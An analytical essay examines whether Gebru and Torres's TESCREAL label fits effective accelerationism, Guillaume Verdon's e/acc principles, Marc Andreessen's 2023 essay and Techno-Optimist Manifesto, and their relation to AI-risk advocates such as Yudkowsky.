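# Extending the TESCREAL label to effective accelerationism, Marc Andreessen's manifesto and Elon Musk

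## The TESCREAL label and the accelerationist movement

TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023. They hold that the seven form a single bundle, and that it is a central reason companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its members want to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little or no regulation.

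The acronym TESCREAL has no letter for effective accelerationism (e/acc), but Gebru and Torres apply it to accelerationists, who want to speed AI up, and to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They also apply it to AI-risk advocates, who believe advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe and want precautions. Whether accelerationists and AI-risk advocates belong to one ideological family, despite opposing each other, depends first on what the label means and what the founders of e/acc believe.

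### Seven ideologies in one word

Gebru and Torres were writing a paper on why AI companies pursue AGI, and they needed a short name for a long list of ideologies. Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL, which lists them in roughly the order in which they had appeared since the late 1980s. Both used the term in public from early 2023, and First Monday published the paper in April 2024. Torres explained the term at length in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. By then the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had used it. Torres took part in the movement for about a decade and now considers it dangerous.

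Torres considers transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and describes it as the project of re-engineering the human species into superior "posthumans", who might be immortal or vastly more intelligent. Brennan's critical essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes it more mildly, as the belief that we should develop and use technologies that could give people very long lives or new senses such as echolocation. The charge that transhumanism continues eugenics is easier to make against a plan for a superior species than against a range of enhancements.

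Torres treats the next three ideologies as variations on transhumanism. Extropianism was its libertarian form in the late 1980s and 1990s, committed to free markets and unlimited technological growth. It is mostly defunct, but Torres keeps it in the acronym because it influenced what followed. Singularitarians expect technological progress to become too fast for humans to comprehend, perhaps because AI begins to improve itself, and they expect this "Singularity" to help bring about a utopia. Modern cosmism goes further. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote its manifesto, foresees people merging with machines, uploading their minds and eventually engineering spacetime.

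Rationalism here means the outlook of the community around the website LessWrong, not the philosophy of Descartes. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009, and its members try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10<sup>58</sup> or more digital people could one day exist. With numbers that large, even a tiny reduction in existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential) can appear to outweigh anything one might do for people alive today.

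Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. The first are that all seven have close ties to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and that many people belong to several of the communities at once. Jaiswal (2025) summarises the First Monday paper, where these reasons appear, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In the Truthdig article, Torres gives the example of the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and compares the ideologies to suburbs that have sprawled into one another until nobody can find the borders.

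The next reason is a shared eschatology, or belief about humanity's final fate, in which AGI will bring paradise if its builders get it right and doom if they do not. Gebru and Torres also find the same discriminatory attitudes throughout the bundle, above all a preoccupation with IQ that they trace to the early eugenicists. Their remaining reason is the bundle's influence, for which they list billionaires and former billionaires, including Musk and Andreessen, who subscribe to the ideologies or to the utopian vision behind them and have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

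Some of these reasons are more useful than others for deciding whether the label applies to people outside the original group. Common ancestry shows where an idea came from, but people can inherit an idea and turn it against its source. Any creed can attract money and influence. The case for counting accelerationists rests mostly on the eschatology, which a newcomer could share with Yudkowsky without ever having read an extropian mailing list.

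### How much a TESCREAList must believe

Torres defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same Truthdig article. The first definition is someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle. The second, later in the article, is anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Torres's examples for the second are Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, the effective altruist philosopher William MacAskill and the former cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried. Accounts of the pair's usage vary in the same way. Wikipedia used "most or all" in July 2024, while elsewhere the criterion is "any or all".

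"Most" of the seven ideologies means at least four, "more than one" means at least two, and "any" means at least one. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities on effective altruist grounds, and has no interest in AI, space or living forever, is a TESCREAList on the "any" reading but not on either of Torres's own definitions. Being "linked" to an ideology is also a much weaker condition than endorsing it.

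Even the strictest version of the label is looser than it looks. If extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variations on transhumanism, a thoroughgoing transhumanist can count as holding four of the seven ideologies, a majority, through what is arguably one commitment. The paper's list of wealthy supporters, as Jaiswal reports it, also includes people who share the techno-utopian vision whether or not they subscribe to the ideologies themselves, so a person could qualify without explicitly holding any of the seven.

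Gebru and Torres can answer that their thesis concerns what drives the AGI race, not who belongs to these movements. They accept that many people working on AGI do not subscribe to these worldviews and may not notice how close they are to them. That is a reasonable position for a claim about causes, but it is less helpful for describing individuals, because two people who are each "linked to more than one" ideology may have no belief in common. One could be a rationalist and an effective altruist, the other an extropian and a cosmist.

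### The origins of e/acc

Effective accelerationism first appeared publicly in May 2022, in a newsletter by four pseudonymous authors and a tweet from one of them, "Beff Jezos", who called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The name is a play on effective altruism. RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024) reports that early readers were variously pleased, critical and baffled. Gebru called the people involved "absolutely bonkers", and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had already become a buzzword.

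On 1 December 2023, the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) identified the pseudonymous Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A voice analysis by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver supported the identification. By then, Andreessen had called him a "patron saint of techno-optimism", Musk had praised his memes, and several dozen Silicon Valley figures had begun to align themselves with the movement. According to Deep Tech Week's speaker biography, *Beff Jezos*, Verdon founded the company Extropic in 2022 to develop chips that use thermodynamic effects to run generative AI on far less energy.

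The older accelerationism is that of the British philosopher Nick Land, who sees capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society and wants it intensified. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022, Verdon and his co-author, "bayeslord", credit Land in a footnote with emphasising the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land has also written of the human species disintegrating as AI improves, whereas Verdon and bayeslord present growth as good for civilization and consciousness, although in their argument that civilization need not stay human.

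### From entropy to AGI

Verdon and bayeslord start their argument from physics. The second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe moves toward maximum entropy, or disorder. To this they add the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation", according to which matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate that energy better. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy.

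The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which relates the probability of a process to the probability of the same process running in reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e<sup>ΔS/k</sup>

Here ΔS is the total entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. The odds of a process running backwards fall exponentially as the entropy it produces increases. But the ratio only compares a process with its own reversal, so it does not rank different possible futures. Concluding that the universe favours energy-hungry civilizations requires England's theory and much more. Torres criticized the argument in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig, December 2023), calling England's theory highly speculative and doubting that Verdon has understood it.

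Verdon and bayeslord argue that life replicates because organisms take in free energy and give off entropy, and more organisms do so faster. In their view, this makes evolution a special case of the physical principle. They see intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since a creature that recognises useful patterns in its surroundings finds more resources. They suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

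Verdon and bayeslord then extend the argument from biology to economics, which England does not do. They describe states and corporations as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. They argue that markets direct resources to whichever of these are useful to civilization as a whole, and that capitalism is therefore itself a kind of intelligence. In support, they cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They infer that a society should protect variance, and that regulation suppresses it. They add that regulators work from crude models and incomplete information, and that a centralised system fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt.

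Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences among organisms that reproduce. Firms do not reproduce in that sense, so the theorem applies to markets only as an analogy. The points about information are stronger, but they do not depend on thermodynamics. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against central planning in 1945. A reader could accept these points and oppose most AI regulation without having any view on entropy.

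Verdon concludes that humanity should climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they use. A type 1 civilization uses all the energy available on its planet, a type 2 all the energy of its star, and a type 3 all the energy of its galaxy. In his view, building AGI is probably the best way to do this, so there is a duty to speed up work on it. Verdon and bayeslord call this following the "will of the universe". They profess no special loyalty to biology, and they expect that consciousness will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars.

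Torres's main objection is that this argument derives an "ought" from an "is". Even if the universe tends toward civilizations that burn more energy, it does not follow that such civilizations are good or that anyone has a duty to promote them. A commenter beneath the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the same point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the ecosystem.

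Verdon and bayeslord wrote seventeen months before Torres's article, but their text contains material for two replies. One is the prudential argument that resistance is futile, because higher intelligence is "statistically favored" and static systems eventually lose to adaptive ones. This does not answer the objection, because a person can be right to resist something that will win anyway. It is also hard to see why an inevitable outcome would need a movement.

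The other reply is better, because several of Verdon and bayeslord's recommendations are conditional. *In order to maintain* life and intelligence, we should seek energy beyond the solar system; *if one seeks* more intelligence in the universe, clinging to the human form is a mistake. These inferences do not commit the fallacy, since the goal supplies the "ought". But then the ethical question is whether the goal is right, and physics can at most help show how to reach it. The conditional version also does little to reassure someone who fears AGI, since an AI that replaced humanity and harnessed the galaxy's energy would still have climbed the Kardashev scale. Verdon and bayeslord do address one form of that worry by claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but they support this only by asserting that evolution and thermodynamics would put zombies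 at a disadvantage. They do not argue that the winners would be human or kind to humans.

### Accelerationists in the bundle from 2023

Torres's June 2023 Truthdig article, published before e/acc became famous, describes a range of positions within the TESCREAL community, from "AI doomers" to "AI accelerationists". Torres places Yudkowsky at one end, because he had argued in Time that governments should be willing to destroy data centres by force to prevent AGI. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, is in the middle. At the other end is Andreessen, who thought doom very unlikely and the development of AI a moral obligation, and who for a time put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. In Torres's view, they all believe that advanced technology is the way for humanity to reach an almost unimaginably good future.

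The article appeared four months before Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, and nearly six before Forbes named Verdon. It refers to accelerationists in general, not to e/acc specifically. That December, Torres wrote about e/acc by name and called it an extension or variant of the bundle. The First Monday paper of April 2024 lists Andreessen and Musk among the bundle's wealthy supporters. Gebru and Torres never added an eighth letter, which would have made e/acc part of TESCREAL by definition. Accelerationists therefore belong only if they share enough of what the seven existing letters stand for, which readers can check against what accelerationists have written.

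## Torres's argument that accelerationists and AI-risk advocates are one family

In a December 2023 article in Truthdig, Torres argued that the disagreement between accelerationists and effective altruists is a dispute within one family, not between two opposed camps, though "family disputes can be vicious". Torres was responding to a popular explanation of events at OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November and taken him back within a week. According to that explanation, effective altruists on the board wanted to slow progress toward AGI, accelerationists wanted to speed it up, and the accelerationists had won.

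Torres asks readers to imagine a map of ideologies, five feet by five feet, on which accelerationism and effective altruism lie about an inch apart. To someone who takes five steps back, they appear to be in the same spot. AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI already causes, such as worker exploitation and biased algorithms, lies about three feet from both.

### The differences Torres grants

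The camps disagree most about how dangerous AGI is. Verdon puts the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe at "zero or near zero". Torres describes the other camp as believing that AGI will kill everyone by default if research on AI's capabilities produces it before safety research has found a way to give it the right values. This camp therefore wants capabilities research to slow down until safety research catches up.

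The two groups also disagree about government. Those who fear AGI want the state to regulate the companies building it. Accelerationists see no point in regulation if the danger is negligible, and most are libertarians who would trust the market even if the danger were significant. They would counter a dangerous AGI with a thousand good ones, so they favour releasing advanced systems openly. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's argument about good guys with guns. Altman had called for regulation, so Torres did not count him as a full accelerationist.

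Torres then narrows the comparison. Effective altruism also includes people who work on global poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI, so Torres thinks "longtermism" is a more accurate name for the cautious camp. That distinction is fair, but it also limits the conclusion to longtermists. An AI-risk advocate who only wants to stop an AI from killing their children, and has no view about settling other galaxies, is not a longtermist, so evidence about longtermists does not show that this person's views are very close to Verdon's.

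### The evidence for a resemblance

Verdon accepts part of this argument. In a 2023 interview he said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things", because both care about civilization and the benefit of all. He calls e/acc "emergent altruism", which works from the bottom up through competition, whereas he sees effective altruism as imposed from the top. By "effective" he means finding the actions with the highest impact on the scope and scale of civilization, and Torres notes that effective altruists also write on their website about having the greatest impact. But Verdon also said in the interview that the two movements ultimately optimize for different things.

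The overlap is clearest on growth. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that if future people are sufficiently well off, a civilization twice as large is twice as good, and he uses this to make a moral case for settling space. He worries about falling populations and technological stagnation, and suggests that AGI could make up for a shortage of workers, including researchers. Verdon and his colleagues want interstellar transport and "pro-population growth policies", and Verdon calls stagnation "far more dangerous than growth".

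Torres's evidence on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they harness, is weaker. In an appendix to *The Precipice*, the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord proposes a fourth type of civilization that would harness the energy of the entire universe, about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts, or roughly 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> times what humanity now controls. Ord is extending the scale there, whereas Verdon tells people to climb it. It is Torres who says that leading longtermists would also call for climbing it.

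Torres is more convincing than Verdon on posthuman successors. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord present their indifference to biology as a "contrast to transhumanism". They compare the view that transhumanism is the only moral path with the old belief that everything revolves around the Earth. Torres replies that most transhumanists have no allegiance to biology either. Ord thinks that preserving humanity forever as it is now could squander its potential, and Bostrom holds that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Verdon doesn't keep to the contrast himself, since he has also called human-machine augmentation the "transhumanist path forward" and said he is "bullish" about funding it.

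Torres also finds links to the older ideologies in the bundle, though some are little more than shared words. Verdon and bayeslord look forward to a "technocapital singularity", the limit they think the growth of intelligence and capital is heading toward. Torres connects this with singularitarianism, but the phrase is Nick Land's, from the 1990s, and Land is not part of the bundle. Verdon's company, Extropic, is named after "extropy", a word the extropians popularized for the opposite of entropy. The name suits a company building thermodynamic chips, whatever its founder thinks of extropianism. Torres's evidence for cosmism is Verdon's own statement that e/acc "adds pinches of cosmism to the basic accelerationist framework", which acknowledges a modest influence.

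The most striking evidence comes from AI-risk advocates. Someone asked on Twitter whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that the term for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, described himself as a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with a mission "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". It took its current name after he changed his mind about the danger.

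These remarks refute the claim that AI-risk advocates are enemies of technology. They are weaker evidence that the advocates and accelerationists belong to one family, since many people who have never heard of extropianism also welcome new technology, except the kinds they think could kill them. AI-risk advocates also make their exception for AGI, the technology accelerationists consider most important.

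Torres would not add a letter to TESCREAL for either camp, because Torres sees "doomer" and "accelerationist" as attitudes within the movement, one cautious about AGI and the other optimistic, rather than as separate ideologies. This is a little awkward, since Torres also regards extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variants of transhumanism, yet each has its own letter. Torres can defend the difference by pointing out that those three variants helped form the bundle, while e/acc arrived later.

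### Common descent

Torres argues that accelerationists and AI-risk advocates are one family in three senses: they descend from the same movements, want the same future, and do the same harm to people alive today. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Torres said in *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, a Tech Won't Save Us podcast interview from the same month, that the seven ideologies "historically grew out of each other" and so form a single tradition about thirty years old. The evidence for this is strong in the case of the best-known AI-risk advocates. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the extropians' mailing list. Yudkowsky later founded rationalism, hired the cosmist Ben Goertzel at his institute, and started the Singularity Summit with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel.

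No similar history links e/acc to the extropians. Its founders cite Jeremy England's physics and Nick Land's view of capitalism, and the name, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, is "a jab against EA". The same essay also suggests that the movement spread because it attracted technologists who did not work on AI but resented the public's growing distrust of their industry. If e/acc grew as a reaction against critics, extropian ancestry is not needed to explain it.

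Torres's best evidence that e/acc descends from the TESCREAL movements comes from Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an extropian since the 1990s. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), Prisco wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" to extropianism. He thought it was about everything the extropians used to discuss on their mailing list, from mind uploading to space expansion, and considered it a new instance of the spirit that extropy, futurism and cosmism share. Torres quotes this conclusion. But Prisco's futurism includes the Italian futurists, early twentieth-century artists who loved trains as symbols of accelerating progress, and nobody has proposed adding them to the TESCREAL acronym. Prisco recognized a resemblance, which doesn't establish descent. On this evidence, e/acc began outside the TESCREAL movements and borrowed ideas from them.

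James Hughes, of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the TESCREAL bundle as a whole. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they argue that it joins philosophies with some mutually exclusive tenets, ignores each one's progressive wing, and works like a conspiracy theory. They were still criticizing the acronym in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

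Torres answers Hughes and Sennesh in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later defence of the label posted on LessWrong. Torres calls the charge of conspiracy theory "risible", because the acronym describes which ideologies gave rise to Silicon Valley's worldview. Torres adds that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before Gebru and Torres had published anything on the subject, and relied on a handful of social media posts. The timing explains why Hughes and Sennesh might have misread the idea, but it does not answer their point about incompatible tenets. A better answer is that ideologies can contradict each other and still share an ancestor, as Catholicism and Calvinism do despite their disagreement about salvation. Incompatible beliefs are still a serious objection to any claim that the ideologies share a vision of the future.

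In the same post, Torres challenges "TESCREAL deniers", naming the philosopher Seth Lazar, to explain the AGI race without mentioning all seven ideologies, which Torres thinks nobody can do. They point out that Goertzel popularized the term "AGI" after getting it from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and that the Singularity Summit helped DeepMind get early funding from Thiel. This is good evidence about how the race started, but it reveals little about Verdon's e/acc movement, which appeared in 2022, when DeepMind and OpenAI were already established. E/acc can only have helped to sustain the race. If it did so in ways the seven ideologies did not, a complete explanation would have to mention it too.

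### A common vision of the future

Torres claims that the two camps want "more or less identical" futures. The one difference in principle that Torres grants is that effective accelerationists aim to maximize energy use, while longtermists aim to maximize moral value, such as the total amount of pleasant experience. Torres thinks this matters little in practice, because capturing more energy might be the best way to create more value.

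Suppose unconscious machines replaced humanity and captured the output of every star in the galaxy. This would be a complete success on the Kardashev scale. Longtermists would consider it a disaster because nobody would be there to enjoy or suffer anything, and Bostrom counts the replacement of biological intelligence by machines that lack consciousness as a type of existential catastrophe. If e/acc wanted only energy, its vision would be the opposite of the longtermist one.

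Verdon and a colleague have written that the loss of consciousness in the universe would be "the absolute worst outcome", and that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish conscious life. Like longtermists, they would therefore condemn a galaxy without consciousness. This supports Torres's claim of a shared vision but weakens Torres's description of e/acc, because energy use cannot be the ultimate goal of people who would reject an unconscious galaxy that used all its energy. The remaining dispute is factual. Verdon and bayeslord believe that conscious intelligences will outcompete unconscious ones, so they see no need for precautions, whereas a longtermist would want to know whether that is true before building the machines.

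In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres calls the worldviews of Yudkowsky and Verdon "identical twins", apart from one significant difference. By Torres's account, Verdon does not mind whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) adopts human values, or even whether it replaces humanity, as long as it is conscious and spreads to the stars. Yudkowsky wants it to have human values so that people like him can survive into the utopia. On this account, the two camps would disagree about a future of machines that are conscious but care nothing for one another and enjoy nothing.

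Torres nevertheless thinks that Yudkowsky and Verdon are both "pro-extinctionist", and quotes Yudkowsky saying that he would accept the sacrifice of all humanity to bring superintelligences into existence. Yudkowsky would accept this only if it were the only way and a reliable one, and if the superintelligences were beings "who still care about each other", remained aware of the world and had fun. Many readers will still find the trade monstrous, but Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he thinks an AGI built with present knowledge would not meet such conditions. He would regard the galaxy of indifferent machines as a catastrophe, while Verdon, as Torres describes him, would have no objection to it, so the "one significant difference" between them concerns what would make the future worth having.

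Torres's academic work treats that kind of difference as important. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) divides ethical views of human extinction into three main positions. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything that would have come afterwards, which is the longtermists' main concern. Pro-extinctionist views hold that our extinction would be better than our survival. Torres finds that further-loss and pro-extinctionist views diverge significantly over extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence. If longtermists hold a further-loss view and Verdon a pro-extinctionist one, they disagree about the event that AI-risk advocates are trying to prevent.

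In a 2024 essay, Brennan concedes to Torres that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other only because they share assumptions: that human minds are not special, that the future will become very strange very quickly, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity "can and should" spread across the stars. Brennan compares this with American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, and "liberal democracy" is a useful name for what they share. But people who share premises do not necessarily share a creed, and Brennan complains that Torres writes as if everyone who believes one of the ideas believes the rest.

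The analogy is a good one, and it can support either side. Knowing that a senator believes in liberal democracy isn't enough to predict how they will vote. But the word "should" in Brennan's last item makes it a goal, so the concession goes further than a common background. People who agree that our descendants ought to fill the galaxy share at least one tenet of a creed.

Torres has since moved closer to Brennan. In the LessWrong post they deny having claimed that all TESCREALists think alike, and say they would not count some effective altruists as TESCREALists. They also require a TESCREAList to hold a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species, though they note that Gebru may disagree. This is much clearer than being "linked to more than one" ideology, but it means that TESCREALists share a vision of the future by definition, and the question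 becomes who holds it. Torres believes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One commenter beneath the post guessed 5 to 10 per cent of adults there, and under 20 per cent of employees at technology companies. Neither Torres nor the commenter offered a survey to support their estimate. Another commenter asked why the existing word "transhumanism" was not enough if the posthuman goal is what matters.

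Torres attributes the remaining quarrels to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of similar groups to magnify what divides them. But whether the differences are small depends on the question. Yudkowsky and Verdon have similar hopes for the distant future but opposite views on what governments should do about AI this year. On that policy question, Yudkowsky might be closest to Torres, who, as Brennan points out, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

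### Common effects on people now

The two camps may also have similar effects on everyone else, whatever they believe. Torres considers them "equally dangerous in their own ways". The critic Molly White had argued something similar a month earlier in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, where she treats both philosophies as a thin veneer over the industry's usual impulses. White argues that followers of both assume superhuman AI is near, and that people who expect it to turn everyone into paperclips, or to cure every disease, are easy to distract from underpaid hidden labour, algorithmic bias and the erosion of artists' rights.

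This version of the claim does not require the two camps to share an ideology, since rivals can cause the same harm. It does require evidence that attention to AGI takes attention away from present harms, and White offers a plausible mechanism but does not measure it. The two camps' policies would also have different effects. Halting the training of larger models would slow some of the harms that concern AI ethicists, including environmental damage, even if the people demanding the halt were thinking only about extinction, while removing regulation would speed up those harms.

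The argument is still current. In October 2026, *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It* (Wallens, 2026) traced the extinction warnings of AI executives and former employees to TESCREAL beliefs. Wallens argues that longtermism conveniently lets AI's supporters rank the technology above the injustices it causes, and asks why companies that believe extinction is imminent do not shut their systems down. That is a fair question for an executive who warns of catastrophe while building a larger model. One possible answer is that a company that stopped alone would leave AI development to less careful rivals, though this answer also serves the company's interests. The question does not apply to Yudkowsky, who has called for a shutdown.

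## Andreessen's manifesto and how accelerationists answered the label

Marc Andreessen was calling himself a TESCREAList by mid-June 2023. According to Truthdig, his Twitter profile for a while read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList", and also listed "AI accelerationist". On 6 June he published an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October.

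Critics quote from both texts, which are easy to confuse. The June essay is a long argument against restricting AI. The manifesto is a creed about technology, markets and growth, and AI is only one of its subjects. Both reach the conclusion Robert Wright describes in his NonZero Newsletter, that regulators should leave technology alone and let it evolve.

### The June essay

Andreessen considers five dangers that people attribute to AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. Fortune (2023) reported that day that he expects benefits ranging from endlessly patient tutors for every child to a "golden age" of creative arts. He worries most that China might win the race for AI dominance.

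Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code, and that evolution has not primed it to fight for survival as it has animals. He concludes that it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But the people who warn about AI risk don't assume that AI will be alive. They fear a system that pursues some objective very competently, whether or not it wants anything, much as a chess program finds the moves that lead to checkmate. Andreessen's objection is stronger when he asks what evidence would falsify their prediction, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

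He then calls AI risk a "millenarian apocalypse cult". To support this, he copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts AI in brackets, so that the coming transformation of society becomes the arrival of AI, followed by utopia or the end of the world. Gebru and Torres also describe a shared belief in paradise or doom through AGI, which is nearly the same diagnosis, but they apply it to accelerationists as well. Andreessen's own language gives their view some support. He announces in both texts that he is "here to bring the good news", and the political scientist Henry Farrell, who counted 113 uses of "We believe" in the manifesto, called it a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress".

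Andreessen, like Torres, groups different movements into one family. He writes that concern about hate speech, misinformation and algorithmic bias "branched off from" the AI-risk movement and partly took it over. This is poor history, since AI ethics developed separately and its researchers have often been hostile to AI-risk advocates. Torres places accelerationists close to effective altruists and AI ethics far from both, while Andreessen puts AI ethics beside AI risk and himself far from both. The groupings differ because Torres sorts people by the distant future they hope for, while Andreessen sorts them by whether they want to restrict AI now.

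### Growth, markets and intelligence in the manifesto

The manifesto begins with the claim that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". Andreessen recognises only three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in developed countries are falling and resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever.

On markets, Andreessen repeats Hayek's case against central planning and cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value. The rest goes to society, so Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". Nordhaus's figure doesn't show how that remainder is distributed, so it is compatible with the figures in Jag Bhalla and Nathan Robinson's Current Affairs article *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should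 Believe In* (2023). The article reports that global personal income grew by $37 trillion between 2009 and 2019, and that the poorest tenth of people received 0.07 per cent of the increase.

Andreessen thinks intelligence and energy drive the whole process, and he wants a feedback loop that pushes both "to infinity". He wants to raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of the rich world, then multiply it by a thousand. An American uses energy at a rate of roughly 10 kilowatts. Eight billion people using a thousand times as much would need about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, nearly half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Andreessen never mentions the Kardashev scale, but this would take humanity most of the way to a type 1 civilization, the first level on the scale that Verdon wants humanity to climb.

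In the manifesto's best-known passage, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that allowing deaths which AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". His examples of preventable deaths are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He counts only the deaths that delay would cause. If hurrying AI also kills people, the same reasoning makes murderers of the people who hurried it. It also makes a murderer of a regulator who insists on testing a new medicine, because testing delays a treatment that could save lives.

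Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". A commentator in Fortune (2023), who was "all for techno-optimism", objected that most of these do not prevent anyone from pursuing Andreessen's goals, but help a society decide how to reach them.

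The manifesto fits some parts of the TESCREAL bundle much better than others:

| Ideology | Nearest passage in the manifesto | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | "Augmented Intelligence", and people joined with machines in "new cybernetic systems" | Partial: the systems he names are companies and networks |
| Extropianism | Free markets and growth without limit | Close |
| Singularitarianism | Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" and an "intelligence takeoff" | Close |
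| Cosmism | Descendants who will "live in the stars" | Partial: he has nothing on uploading minds or engineering spacetime |
| Rationalism | Free inquiry and the scientific method | Slight: millions of people share these values |
| Effective altruism | Innovation as philanthropy | Poor: profit replaces the donor's calculations |
| Longtermism | A population of 50 billion, and then far more on other planets | Partial: he wants the people but rejects "existential risk" |

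Andreessen certainly meets Torres's looser definition of a TESCREAList, someone "linked to more than one" of these ideologies. Whether he endorses "most or all" of them depends on how many partial matches count.

The table leaves out his statement that "we are not Utopians". He claims to follow the economist Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", which means taking people as they are, and he lists Thomas More's *Utopia* among his enemies. Yet he titled this part of the manifesto "Not Utopia, But Close Enough". In June he had written that if machines replaced all human labour the result would be a "material utopia", and added, "We should be so lucky." He rejects a perfect society designed by planners, but he doesn't object to what Gebru and Torres mean by utopia, which is a future of radical abundance among the stars. Taking people as they are does depart from transhumanism, which aims to change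 them.

Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints" in place of references. Beff Jezos and bayeslord come first, and the list also includes Nick Land and Kurzweil. About twenty are economists, from Adam Smith to Milton Friedman, and one, John Galt, is a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill and Ord are missing. From this list alone, a reader would take Andreessen for a free-market libertarian interested in futurism.

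### How critics placed him in the bundle

Bhalla and Robinson call the manifesto "a perfect example" of TESCREAL in one paragraph near the end of an essay mostly about economics. They argue that Andreessen expects a technological miracle to augment human capacities and bring endless abundance, and that he comes close to eugenics by quoting a fascist and believing in Nietzschean supermen.

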